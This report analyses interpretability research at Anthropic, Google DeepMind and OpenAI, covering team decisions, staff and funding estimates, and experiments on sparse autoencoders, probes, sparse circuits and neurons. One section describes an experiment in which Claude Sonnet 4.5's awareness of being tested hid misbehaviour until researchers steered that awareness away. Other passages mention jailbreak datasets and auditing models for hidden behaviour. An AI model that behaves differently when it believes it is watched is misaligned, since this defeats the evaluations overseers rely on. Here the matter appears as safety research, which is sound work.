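The team kept helping people with other priorities after the pivot. Three weeks after announcing it, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which outside groups can use for ambitious research. It has since published informal updates as the Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic". In one, it reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models.

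Arthur Conmy moved to Anthropic in June 2026. He had signed the decision of March 2025, and the team credits him with the definition of mechanistic interpretability that it uses, so he probably did not leave because he objected to the new direction. The field has not lost his work, just as it did not lose McGrath's. But Anthropic had already gained Leike and apparently Mossing from OpenAI, and Conmy's move made even more of the field's experienced people dependent on one company's plans.

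### Who made the decision

Nanda and colleagues anticipated that readers might suspect them of trying to prove themselves useful to Google. They denied it and said they had a lot of autonomy. The denial is weak evidence, because employees writing publicly about their employer would probably say this whether or not it was true.

The timing is better evidence. Nanda had been pessimistic since mid-2024, the experiments and the decision on autoencoders followed, and in July 2025 he described the most ambitious hopes as probably dead. Researchers with no stake in Google's products, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. Nanda also mentioned to Wiblin that his manager had always thought the shutdown project boring. He pursued it anyway, which he could not have done on a tightly controlled team, and later decided that the manager had been right.

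Management did have some influence, chiefly through Shah. He signed the March decision, and in the December statement the team thanked him for years of discussion and for being right about many of its points well before the team was. His department also set up an Applied Interpretability subteam, for which Google DeepMind advertised jobs making models safer in production. Nanda told Wiblin that most people who improve safety at the company do so by giving senior colleagues such as Shah good evidence and techniques that are ready to use. A team that sees its role this way always has a reason to prefer work that will be useful soon, even without orders from management.

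The documents therefore suggest that the team made the decision itself, with the head of its department as an early and persuasive advocate. They contain no sign that Google's executives asked for the change, cut the team's budget or threatened to cut it. A promise from those executives to keep funding interpretability would not have prevented the change, because the team itself had lost confidence in the ambitious programme.

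## Counts of researchers, money and papers

The best published figure for the size of any of these teams dates from April 2024, when Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote in a recruiting notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that their team had 17 people. They guessed that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, which would mean that Anthropic employed about a third of the field. The evidence for later dates, and for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at any date, is mostly author lists and job advertisements.

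### Team sizes

Anthropic's team was new and growing quickly. It hired ten people in 2023 and more in early 2024. If all ten were still there that April, at most seven of its 17 members had joined before 2023. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company wrote that it was adding engineers and scientists but had no vacancies for managers. Some reference sites put the team at 50, a figure with no traceable source. It may have been miscopied from the 2024 notice, which gave 50 as an estimate for the entire field.

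Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind appears to be smaller. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, has eight authors. The decision on sparse autoencoders that March also had eight, but one was Rohin Shah, who runs the wider department. The team's Applied Interpretability subteam added few people at first, since the plan was to start it with Arthur Conmy and one recruit. A count of Nanda's team excludes other groups at the company that do interpretability research by tracing a model's behaviour to particular training data.

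The author lists of OpenAI's papers on sparse autoencoders and sparse circuits are the best guide to how many interpretability researchers it has. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026) shows that the company was still recruiting for its interpretability team on 7 March 2026, two months before Dan Mossing's name appeared on an Anthropic paper. It doesn't show whether the team was growing or replacing someone.

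| Company | Date | People | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2024 | 17 | The team's own count |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | 7 | Authors of the autoencoder paper, without the two who had left |
| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 7 | Names on the autoencoder decision, without the head of department |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | 6 | Authors of the sparse-circuits paper |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 8 | Names on the strategy statement |

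Anthropic's figure of 17 can be used to check roughly how well author lists count staff. The articles in the April 2024 bulletin list 13 different authors, so counting authors would miss about a quarter of the staff. If Google DeepMind's list is incomplete to the same degree, its eight names represent ten or eleven people.

Author counts can also understate or overstate a team's size by much more. Lindsey alone signed the announcement of Anthropic's new priorities in December 2026, while the company's first interpretability paper, in 2021, had 25 authors, not all of them interpretability researchers. Even a company's own count depends on whom it includes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic was setting up a working group on more readable model designs as part of both its interpretability team and the team that trains new models.

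### The companies' share of the field

By a rough calculation, the three companies had a little over half of the full-time positions in spring 2024. Anthropic had 17. Google DeepMind had about seven, if its team was as large then as it was a year later. A low estimate for OpenAI is three, counting only Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing, who all continued to publish on the subject there. A high estimate is seven, counting the June paper's remaining authors.

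Low estimate: (17 + 7 + 3) / 50 = 27 / 50 = 54%

High estimate: (17 + 7 + 7) / 50 = 31 / 50 = 62%

The total of 50 is the least reliable number here. Olah and his colleagues guessed it, and they probably knew the other company teams better than they knew university groups in distant countries. The low estimate drops to 39% if the true total was 70, and the high estimate rises to 78% if it was 40.

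By the following summer the field was much larger, though nobody seems to have counted it carefully. Introducing his two-part 2025 interview with Nanda, published by 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin mentioned "hundreds of people" in the field in one part and "potentially hundreds" in the other. A host's opening remarks set only a loose limit, so it is safer to try a wide range of totals, from 200 to 500.

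The companies' numbers for that summer are also uncertain. The low estimate is still 27, which assumes that Anthropic's team had not grown. The high estimate is 50. It assumes that Anthropic kept hiring ten people a year for 15 months and lost nobody, which brings its team to about 30. It also allows ten people each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to cover those missing from the author lists.

Lowest share: 27 / 500 = 5%

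Highest share: 50 / 200 = 25%

The two totals are not directly comparable, because Olah and his colleagues counted full-time positions, while Wiblin was talking about everyone who contributes, including students and people who work on interpretability for a few months. The companies' share probably fell in the little over a year between the two estimates, since new people were entering the field much faster than these teams were hiring, but the apparent drop of more than half may overstate the change. If there were 300 contributors in 2025 and a third of them had full-time research jobs, the companies would have had between 27% and 50% of those jobs, which is not far below the estimate for 2024.

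Workshop submissions could give a better count of researchers, but only after someone had matched names across papers. One student may submit three papers in a year when a company engineer submits none.

### One review, sorted by employer

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review of January 2025, gives a small example of how much the share depends on the method of counting. Its 29 authors had these employers at the time:

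| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9 |
| Apollo Research | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| OpenAI | 0 |
| Other nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | 9 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ 5 of the review's 29 authors, or 17%. Without the staff of Apollo, which led the review, the share is 5 of 23, or 22%.

Counting employment on a single date also leaves out people who changed jobs around that time. Tom McGrath and William Saunders had recently left one of the three companies, and Bilal Chughtai soon joined one. Including them brings the total to 8 of 29, or 28%.

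These percentages are not a reliable measure of the field as a whole, because the organisers chose whom to invite. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, for example, although the company had published a paper on sparse autoencoders only seven months earlier. The list is better evidence that people outside the companies could write an authoritative account of the subject, since 24 of the 29 worked elsewhere.

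### Where the researchers come from

Companies and universities depend on each other. The requirements in *Researcher*, OpenAI's advertisement for an interpretability post, include a PhD or research experience in computer science or a related field, and at least two years of research engineering. The companies therefore rely on training that universities and other employers have paid for. In mid-2023 most members of Anthropic's team had come from other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience, and one had paused a PhD to join.

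Some of these moves take people out of universities early. Nanda told Wiblin that he persuaded Josh Engels to drop out of an interpretability PhD a few years early and join Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks this was the right decision, but admits he is very biased. He sees a PhD as an environment for gaining skills, and thinks a student who is offered a good research job has already got what the PhD was for.

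But he also mentioned the opposing argument that the field needs more people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this because supervisors seldom stop students from working on whatever they like. Managers in companies allow less freedom, and Google DeepMind warned applicants for its Applied Interpretability posts that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD. A student who moves to such a job stays in the field and probably has better computers and models to work with, but the field may lose someone who would have chosen their own research questions.

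Training programmes are a more efficient route for the companies. MATS lists about 50 alumni for Nanda alone. If he trained them over his four years in the field, he averaged 12 or 13 a year, slightly more than the ten people Anthropic's whole team hired in 2023. By July 2025, seven of them, about 14%, had joined frontier companies.

These trainees make a count by employer harder to interpret. A MATS scholar is not on Google's payroll and would appear in the table above under training programmes, but a Google DeepMind employee helps to choose the project and supervises it. If Google DeepMind had no time for this work or stopped allowing it, the programme would lose one of its most productive mentors without any change in the company's headcount. MATS could look for other mentors, and some of Nanda's alumni would by now be experienced enough to do the job.

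### Money

None of the companies has announced a budget for interpretability, but an outsider can estimate what they spend on researchers' pay. OpenAI advertised its post at $380,000 to $500,000 a year. If all three companies pay at this rate, salaries come to about $10 million a year for the low estimate of 27 researchers at the lower salary, and $25 million for the high estimate of 50 at the higher salary. Shares, which can be worth more than the salary at such companies, would add to this.

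These amounts are small for a frontier laboratory. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, or about $54 million a day. The annual salaries of all three interpretability teams equal less than half a day of spending at that rate. Computing power probably costs much more than salaries, but even if it costs ten times as much, the total is $275 million, or about five days of Anthropic's spending.

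A company in that position would save little by closing its interpretability team, so competition for chips and experienced researchers is a more serious threat than ordinary cost-cutting. The chips that train a large sparse autoencoder could instead train or run a product, and the researchers could work on other projects. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly ran into this problem. Low cost also gives an interpretability team only limited protection because senior managers can end an activity that accounts for a fraction of one percent of spending without much effect on their plans.

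Paying the three teams' salaries would cost a foundation or government $10 million to $25 million a year. OpenAI's grant scheme of December 2023 offered $10 million once, not all of it for interpretability. At OpenAI's own rates of pay, that would support 20 to 26 researchers for one year. It would support more people at a university, where students cost far less. Outside funders often make grants for AI safety in general, so their spending on interpretability is as hard to isolate as the companies' own.

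A large foundation could therefore take over the salaries and pay for many students as well. Matching the computing power would be much harder. If computing costs ten times as much as pay, as assumed above, replacing both would cost between $110 million and $275 million a year. The multiple of ten is only an illustration, but computing would be harder to fund than salaries at any large multiple.

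### Papers and posts

Publication counts are useful because outsiders can check them. Anthropic sorts the posts on its research pages by team, so readers can compare how much it publishes on interpretability with how much it publishes on other work.

| Anthropic team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 |
| Frontier Red Team | 38 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Engineering | 30 |
| Societal Impacts | 30 |
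| Economics | 28 |
| Science | 20 |

Even at the company best known for interpretability, most published safety research is about other subjects. Interpretability has 35 of the 231 posts, or 15%. Its share rises to 35 of 123, or 28%, when counting only the three teams whose work is closest to technical safety (Alignment, Interpretability and the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities).

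The number of papers is a poor measure of effort because a short note counts the same as a paper based on 30 million features. It also leaves out work that a company does not publish, and this omission is likely to grow as the teams move towards practical work. Google DeepMind told applicants that they would spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods. Some of their work would involve details of Gemini that they could not publish, although they could often remove those details or repeat the experiment on an open model.

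Conmy had already done a project of this kind. He helped build safeguards that read the internals of Gemini models in commercial use, and much of the difficulty was in getting those readings from software that engineers had heavily optimised for speed. Later projects at the company can reuse this work, but researchers elsewhere cannot, and it would add little or nothing to a count of papers. If these companies publish fewer papers after the changes of December 2025 and December 2026, they may be doing less interpretability, or only doing more of it in private.

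### Whether outside researchers followed the companies

Counts of papers on sparse autoencoders can help test how much the companies influence outside researchers. Anthropic made the method famous with *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and Google DeepMind publicly gave it a lower priority in March 2025. If outsiders take their questions from the companies, the number of papers should have risen sharply after Anthropic's paper and fallen after Google DeepMind's decision.

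Outside researchers took up the method in the first period. Six months after Anthropic's paper, the team recommended *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Bau and four others, in its bulletin. They trained autoencoders at many points in a small open model with 70 million weights, then searched for the features responsible for particular behaviour. Human raters found these features much easier to interpret than neurons, and removing a few of them could destroy the model's ability to do a task. Anthropic's researchers said in the same bulletin that their reading list was far from complete because the field was moving so fast.

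The order of events does not prove that Anthropic caused this, however. A group outside the three companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published similar results with sparse autoencoders in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic did. By April 2024, Cunningham was writing for Anthropic's bulletin. Anyone who took superposition seriously could evidently have come up with the idea, and some of the later papers would have appeared even if Anthropic had published nothing. Anthropic's fame probably brought the method to many more people than Cunningham's group could have alone, but the number of papers is not enough to tell how many.

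Evidence for a decline after March 2025 is thinner. Google DeepMind told applicants that its close connection to the field, through MATS for example, meant that it could "reprioritise some of the community's work". This was the team's belief about its influence, stated in an advertisement meant to attract people, and not a measurement. The company released a new set of autoencoders that December, which would have made further papers easier to write. Showing whether there was a decline, and when it began, would take a month-by-month count of papers on the method.

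Such a count could mislead because the field was growing, so the number of autoencoder papers could rise while interest in autoencoders fell. If outsiders published 100 interpretability papers in one year, 20 of them on autoencoders, and 400 the next year, 40 of them on autoencoders, the number would double but the share would drop from 20% to 10%. The count would also lag behind changes in research, since a paper that appears in May 2025 may describe work that its authors started the previous autumn, before they had heard of Google DeepMind's decision.

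#### Imitation and independent judgement

Even a perfect count of papers would not show why researchers changed topics. If the share of papers on autoencoders halved in the year after March 2025, outsiders might have followed Google DeepMind because they trusted Nanda's judgement or wanted a job on his team. They might equally have reached the same conclusion on their own, since some of the disappointing results came from outside groups. Or they might have used autoencoders because it was convenient, as Google DeepMind's free ones made the method cheap, and moved on when something else became convenient.

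The field depends much more on the company if outsiders were imitating it than if they were judging independently. Imitation would spread a mistaken decision through the field and leave few people to discover the mistake. If outsiders were judging independently, the field would have lost little from the company's decision beyond the team's own work.

Comparing outside groups that have close ties to Google DeepMind, such as a mentor from the team, with groups that have none would be more informative than a total. Suppose that 60% of the papers from each kind of group were about autoencoders before the decision, and that a year later the share is 20% for the groups with ties and 50% for the others. The share has fallen by 30 points more in the groups with ties, and that difference is a first estimate of the company's influence.

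But students choose their mentors, and those who already shared Nanda's doubts about ambitious interpretability had more reason to apply to him. Some of the 30 points would then reflect opinions they held before they met him. Interviews and project proposals written before the decision could help show which researchers were already planning to change direction.

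## Experiments behind the changes of direction

Published experiments gave Google DeepMind's team good reason to turn away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025, but weaker reason to stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks that December. By the time Anthropic reduced its own work of this kind a year later, some of the newest results supported continuing it.

### Detecting harmful requests

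Smith and colleagues wanted a task that people outside interpretability would care about, so they tried to detect harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They added jailbreaks (text written to trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

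The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks and innocent disguises absent from the training data. They expected this test to favour autoencoders. A plain probe uses all the activations at once and may pick up an accident of the training data, such as its punctuation. A probe restricted to a few features, such as danger or violence, should be less prone to this.

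The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one:

AUROC = P(score of harmful request > score of harmless request)

Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

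The plain probe scored 1.0 on requests like those in training and about 0.999 on unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. Its score on unfamiliar requests was 0.048 lower, at about 0.95, so it put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in 1,000. The autoencoder had evidently lost some of the information about harm.

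This is good evidence that a plain probe was the better tool here. But the task could hardly have shown autoencoders to be better, because a baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. The plain probe also benefited from the autoencoders, whose features revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

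Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the experiment did not measure how well autoencoders represent a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse, because a classifier that uses a few sensible concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. Another commenter pointed out that the model's notion of harm might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A plain probe would learn the datasets' notion, while the autoencoder might find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test of this possibility.

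Smith and colleagues had similar doubts. They couldn't tell whether their autoencoders had missed the relevant concepts or whether "harmful intent" is a loose mixture of many concepts, which even an ideal autoencoder would split up. Nanda replied to Marks that the size of the gap counted against autoencoders on either explanation, because people need to detect harmful intent. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

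### Tests by other groups

The closest outside comparison is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested autoencoder probes on many datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce examples, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. The autoencoder probes occasionally performed best on a single dataset. To see whether they helped overall, the researchers compared combinations of probing methods with and without autoencoders, and found that those with autoencoders were not consistently better.

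The researchers had hoped for the opposite result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early scores misled them several times, then no longer looked like improvements once they found a stronger baseline. The autoencoders did expose faults in a dataset, but the researchers could find similar faults by looking at the texts on which a plain probe fired most strongly.

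This study was only partly independent of Google DeepMind. Kantamneni and Engels were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but their co-authors Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan were at DeepMind, and Engels later joined their team. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of reporting a negative result if autoencoders make poor probes, and a 30% chance if they make good ones. One negative report multiplies the odds that they make poor probes by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A second negative report from an unconnected group raises the multiplier to about 7.1. If the second group shares the first one's people and assumptions, the multiplier could stay close to 2.7.

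Other negative results came from groups with fewer ties to the team. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which plain probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on Stanford University's website, notes that autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, the main benchmark for comparing steering methods.

Anthropic researchers trained a classifier to detect requests that might help someone misuse biology, using each autoencoder feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. They reported that this gave autoencoders a slight advantage over plain probes. Smith and colleagues tried the same method on harmful intent and gained little, perhaps because Gemma's representation of the relevant information is concentrated at the end of the user's message. They add that in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, the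 method sometimes helped but did not consistently beat probes that can attend to the whole prompt.

Marks thought researchers had been choosing the wrong tasks, and that interpretability is most valuable when nobody can collect the examples a probe needs. His group's example was a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The group inspected the classifier's features and removed those for gender, without any data that separated gender from occupation. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked. Marks accepted that this weakened his evidence, though not his argument that harder cases of the same kind exist.

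### What a reconstruction leaves out

Researchers who use an autoencoder to explain a whole model need it to keep nearly everything the model uses. They can test this by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

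Many papers report the result as "loss recovered". Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warns that this makes autoencoders look much better than they are, and a reply gives an example. The original model has a loss of 2, the model with an autoencoder has a loss of 3, and the model with the activations at that point set to zero has a loss of 13:

loss recovered = (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%

A model that has lost most of its abilities can still score 91% on this measure, because it is compared with a model that can barely predict anything. Raising the loss from 2 to 3 lowers the typical probability of the correct word from about 14% to only 5%.

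Bushnaq prefers to ask how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, whose loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of the original computing power. He guessed that most others were between a hundredth and a tenth, or worse. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several. The conversion is rough because it extrapolates from general trends in training. One reply argued that a tool could be useful despite such losses.

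Good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

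*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions, because their statistical method produced false positives. Interpretability methods can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The affected methods include probes as well as autoencoders, so the paper gives a reason to use better controls rather than to adopt Google DeepMind's preferred tools.

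#### Whether better autoencoders would help

Smith and colleagues admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that engineers could fix. Bushnaq gives an argument for a fundamental flaw, using the example of a model that represents each of 1,000 animals by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit looks up facts about elephants, so it reads the "elephant" direction. Another predicts whether a person with allergies will sneeze, so it reads the "furry" direction.

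An autoencoder has to represent the activations as a single sum of features. If the features are animals, the elephant circuit is simple, but the allergy circuit has connections to every furry animal. If they are attributes, the allergy circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has up to 50 connections. The autoencoder can't use both sets at full strength, because each already adds up to the full activations. A commenter objected that if elephants are only bundles of attributes, the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replied that some circuits would still be unreadable in those units. Nobody in the exchange showed how often real models work this way, but if they often do, a larger autoencoder would not solve the problem.

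### Subtracting test awareness

Nanda argues for simple methods from Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which brought out misbehaviour that the model's awareness of being tested had hidden. The researchers recorded Claude's activations on a prompt meaning "you're in a test" and on one meaning "you are talking to a real user". The difference between them gave a direction, v, which they subtracted from the activations, a, during the safety tests:

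v = a(test) − a(real user)

a′ = a − c · v

The coefficient c sets how strongly the researchers steer. If an activation is 5 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, v is 3 for that activation, and steering with c = 1 lowers the activation by 3 wherever they apply v. Activations that are equal on both prompts don't change. The method doesn't need a second network or a list of features.

The experiment supports using simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to change. Autoencoders also did badly on AxBench in that situation. But a team that had never suspected test awareness would not have known which two prompts to write, and Nanda still thinks autoencoders are "pretty great" for looking for concepts that researchers don't yet suspect.

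One experiment on one model cannot show that simple methods are usually enough. Anthropic's team had the same result and kept working on transcoders and attention circuits, although its priorities were already starting to shift.

### Smaller circuits in sparse models

OpenAI's sparse models are the best evidence that full explanations are possible, at least in small networks. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

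The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the sparse model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced the removed parts with their average activations. They then did the same to an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall. The circuits left in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

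The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Knowing this, one can predict that the model should mistakenly close a nested list with one bracket when the list is long, because the average falls as the text grows. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 symbols give 0.02.

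The model failed as the explanation predicted, on inputs the researchers had not used to find that explanation, and similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. A correct prediction on new inputs is stronger evidence than a plausible story about a circuit. It also meets Google DeepMind's own standard, a prediction that someone outside interpretability could check.

Each explanation took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers chose circuits that looked simple. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports a broader test, in which an automated system tried to explain individual weights and checked its explanations on new text. It succeeded for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, which were designed to be readable, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary ones.

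The method also takes far too much compute for frontier models. Making a model sparser makes its circuits easier to interpret but makes it worse at predicting code, and using a larger model recovers only some of the lost performance while requiring more compute. Gao and colleagues have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, so that researchers could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, but the results were preliminary. Researchers who wanted a general theory of networks had good reason to continue, but the method was of little use for checking the next version of Gemini.

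### Cammarata's reinterpretation of neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that ordinary networks were readable all along. He revisits the examples that had persuaded researchers, including him, that they needed something like an autoencoder.

The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata's team re-examined it, according to a Chinese press report, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Researchers had relied on pictures generated by feature visualisation, but these tended to include whiskers and fur because the network had trained on so many photographs of cats and dogs. Cammarata's team generated pictures that activated the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. They concluded that it detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and the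 spray from a fireboat, and that round objects suppress it.

The team similarly reinterpreted the "dog" neurons from the car circuit, finding that they respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many cars do.

#### An experiment with ten neurons

According to 高, Cammarata also directly tested superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room. He cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If the idea were right, these 10 neurons should have been very hard to interpret, but each had a clear, though broader, role. One covered curves and rings, replacing 10 neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

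This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but it may not apply to other layers. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and an early image layer detects curves and edges, which occur together in almost every photograph. A language model has to store thousands of rare facts and names, so it would benefit more from overlapping them.

Cammarata reports a second experiment in which he kept InceptionV1's size and training data but used newer design features that help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If he is right, much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1 came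 from faults in its design.

The evidence is less settled for language models. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron directions in Qwen3-32B have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. For example, his neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher might count the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines as a single topic, while another might count them as three.

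#### Tests on language models

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, sought stronger evidence for these claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-authored. They studied an open Qwen model that divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each word to only a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons on each word, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

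They then had AI agents describe what makes each neuron fire. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a rough description such as "about Colorado" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired. Gao had recommended this kind of test to defenders of ambitious interpretability, and the descriptions did fairly well on it.

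inneratom-ai found that the 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are in the count. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active on every word, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The best ranking of all the neurons together brought this down to 12%. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the system that assigns words to experts, since sorting the words with an ordinary clustering program produced almost the same effect. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the Qwen model.

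testingthewaters was more concerned about the choice of texts. Safety researchers need explanations that still work in strange situations, so they should test descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A description should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. By these standards, high accuracy on ordinary text says little about whether neurons would expose a deceptive model.

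Outside support for interpreting neurons began before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors expects superposition in this list, because the model has far more to store there than it has room for, but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would cause too much interference. Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test used activations from the residual stream, so readable neurons would not show that the team was wrong about what it measured.

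#### Neurons on a practical task

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons on tasks similar to Google DeepMind's. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model.

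The neurons needed no labels or extra training, so they are attractive when nobody has examples of the behaviour to be detected. A team that has such examples would still do better with a probe. Cammarata's argument removes a reason to think complete explanation is hopeless, but it does not make complete explanation the best way to catch harmful requests today.

### Scientific and corporate causes

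The best explanation for Google DeepMind's March 2025 decision about autoencoders is scientific. Researchers outside the company, some of whom had wanted autoencoders to succeed, found similar weaknesses in probing, steering and reconstruction. Even Marks, who disputed the main experiment, agreed that people who had hoped autoencoders would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should lower their expectations. A university group with the same data and no products to protect could easily have made the same choice.

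The December 2025 decision went further than these results justified. Most of the experiments tested one method, so they could not show that full reverse-engineering was impossible. OpenAI had also published its sparse circuits only a few weeks earlier. Gao knew about the same failures and chose to continue. The Stanford essay *Methodological disaster zone* contrasts interpretability researchers with those who refine models after their main training, who also had problems but declared no crisis and kept working.

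Marks gave a reason for the larger step. He argued that when a method that explains nothing beats autoencoders, people should think less of interpretability in general as well as of autoencoders. But this reasoning applies only if the important future problems resemble the tasks on which simple methods won. The experiments can't be used to check this, so the researchers had to rely on judgement about future AI and how soon it will arrive. Google DeepMind's need to make Gemini safe that year could have decided the choice.

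Company needs explain more of Anthropic's change. Lindsey's stated reasons were less informative written reasoning, real misbehaviour by models and the need to predict the effects of training. Lindsey did not cite a failed attempt to explain a network, although the team's earlier difficulties with circuit tracing probably made the change easier. Outside researchers share the concern about safety, but they don't have a commercial model whose cyberattacks they must investigate. The evidence on neurons had also become more encouraging by then, but it arrived too late to affect most of the year-long shift. Some of it came from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but Anthropic's trainees had found some of it themselves.

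Scientific findings explain OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in 2024 less well than they explain the other changes of direction. No published experiment had discredited the team's interpretability work, and three weeks later the company was promoting its autoencoder results as progress. The complaints at the time were about computing power and priorities.

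## Model access, tools and teams outside the three companies

If Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI stopped doing interpretability research, researchers elsewhere could continue most of their current work, because they mainly study open models with software they can copy and run themselves. The company's research on its own unreleased models would be harder to replace, because few outsiders can examine those models closely.

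### The main outside groups

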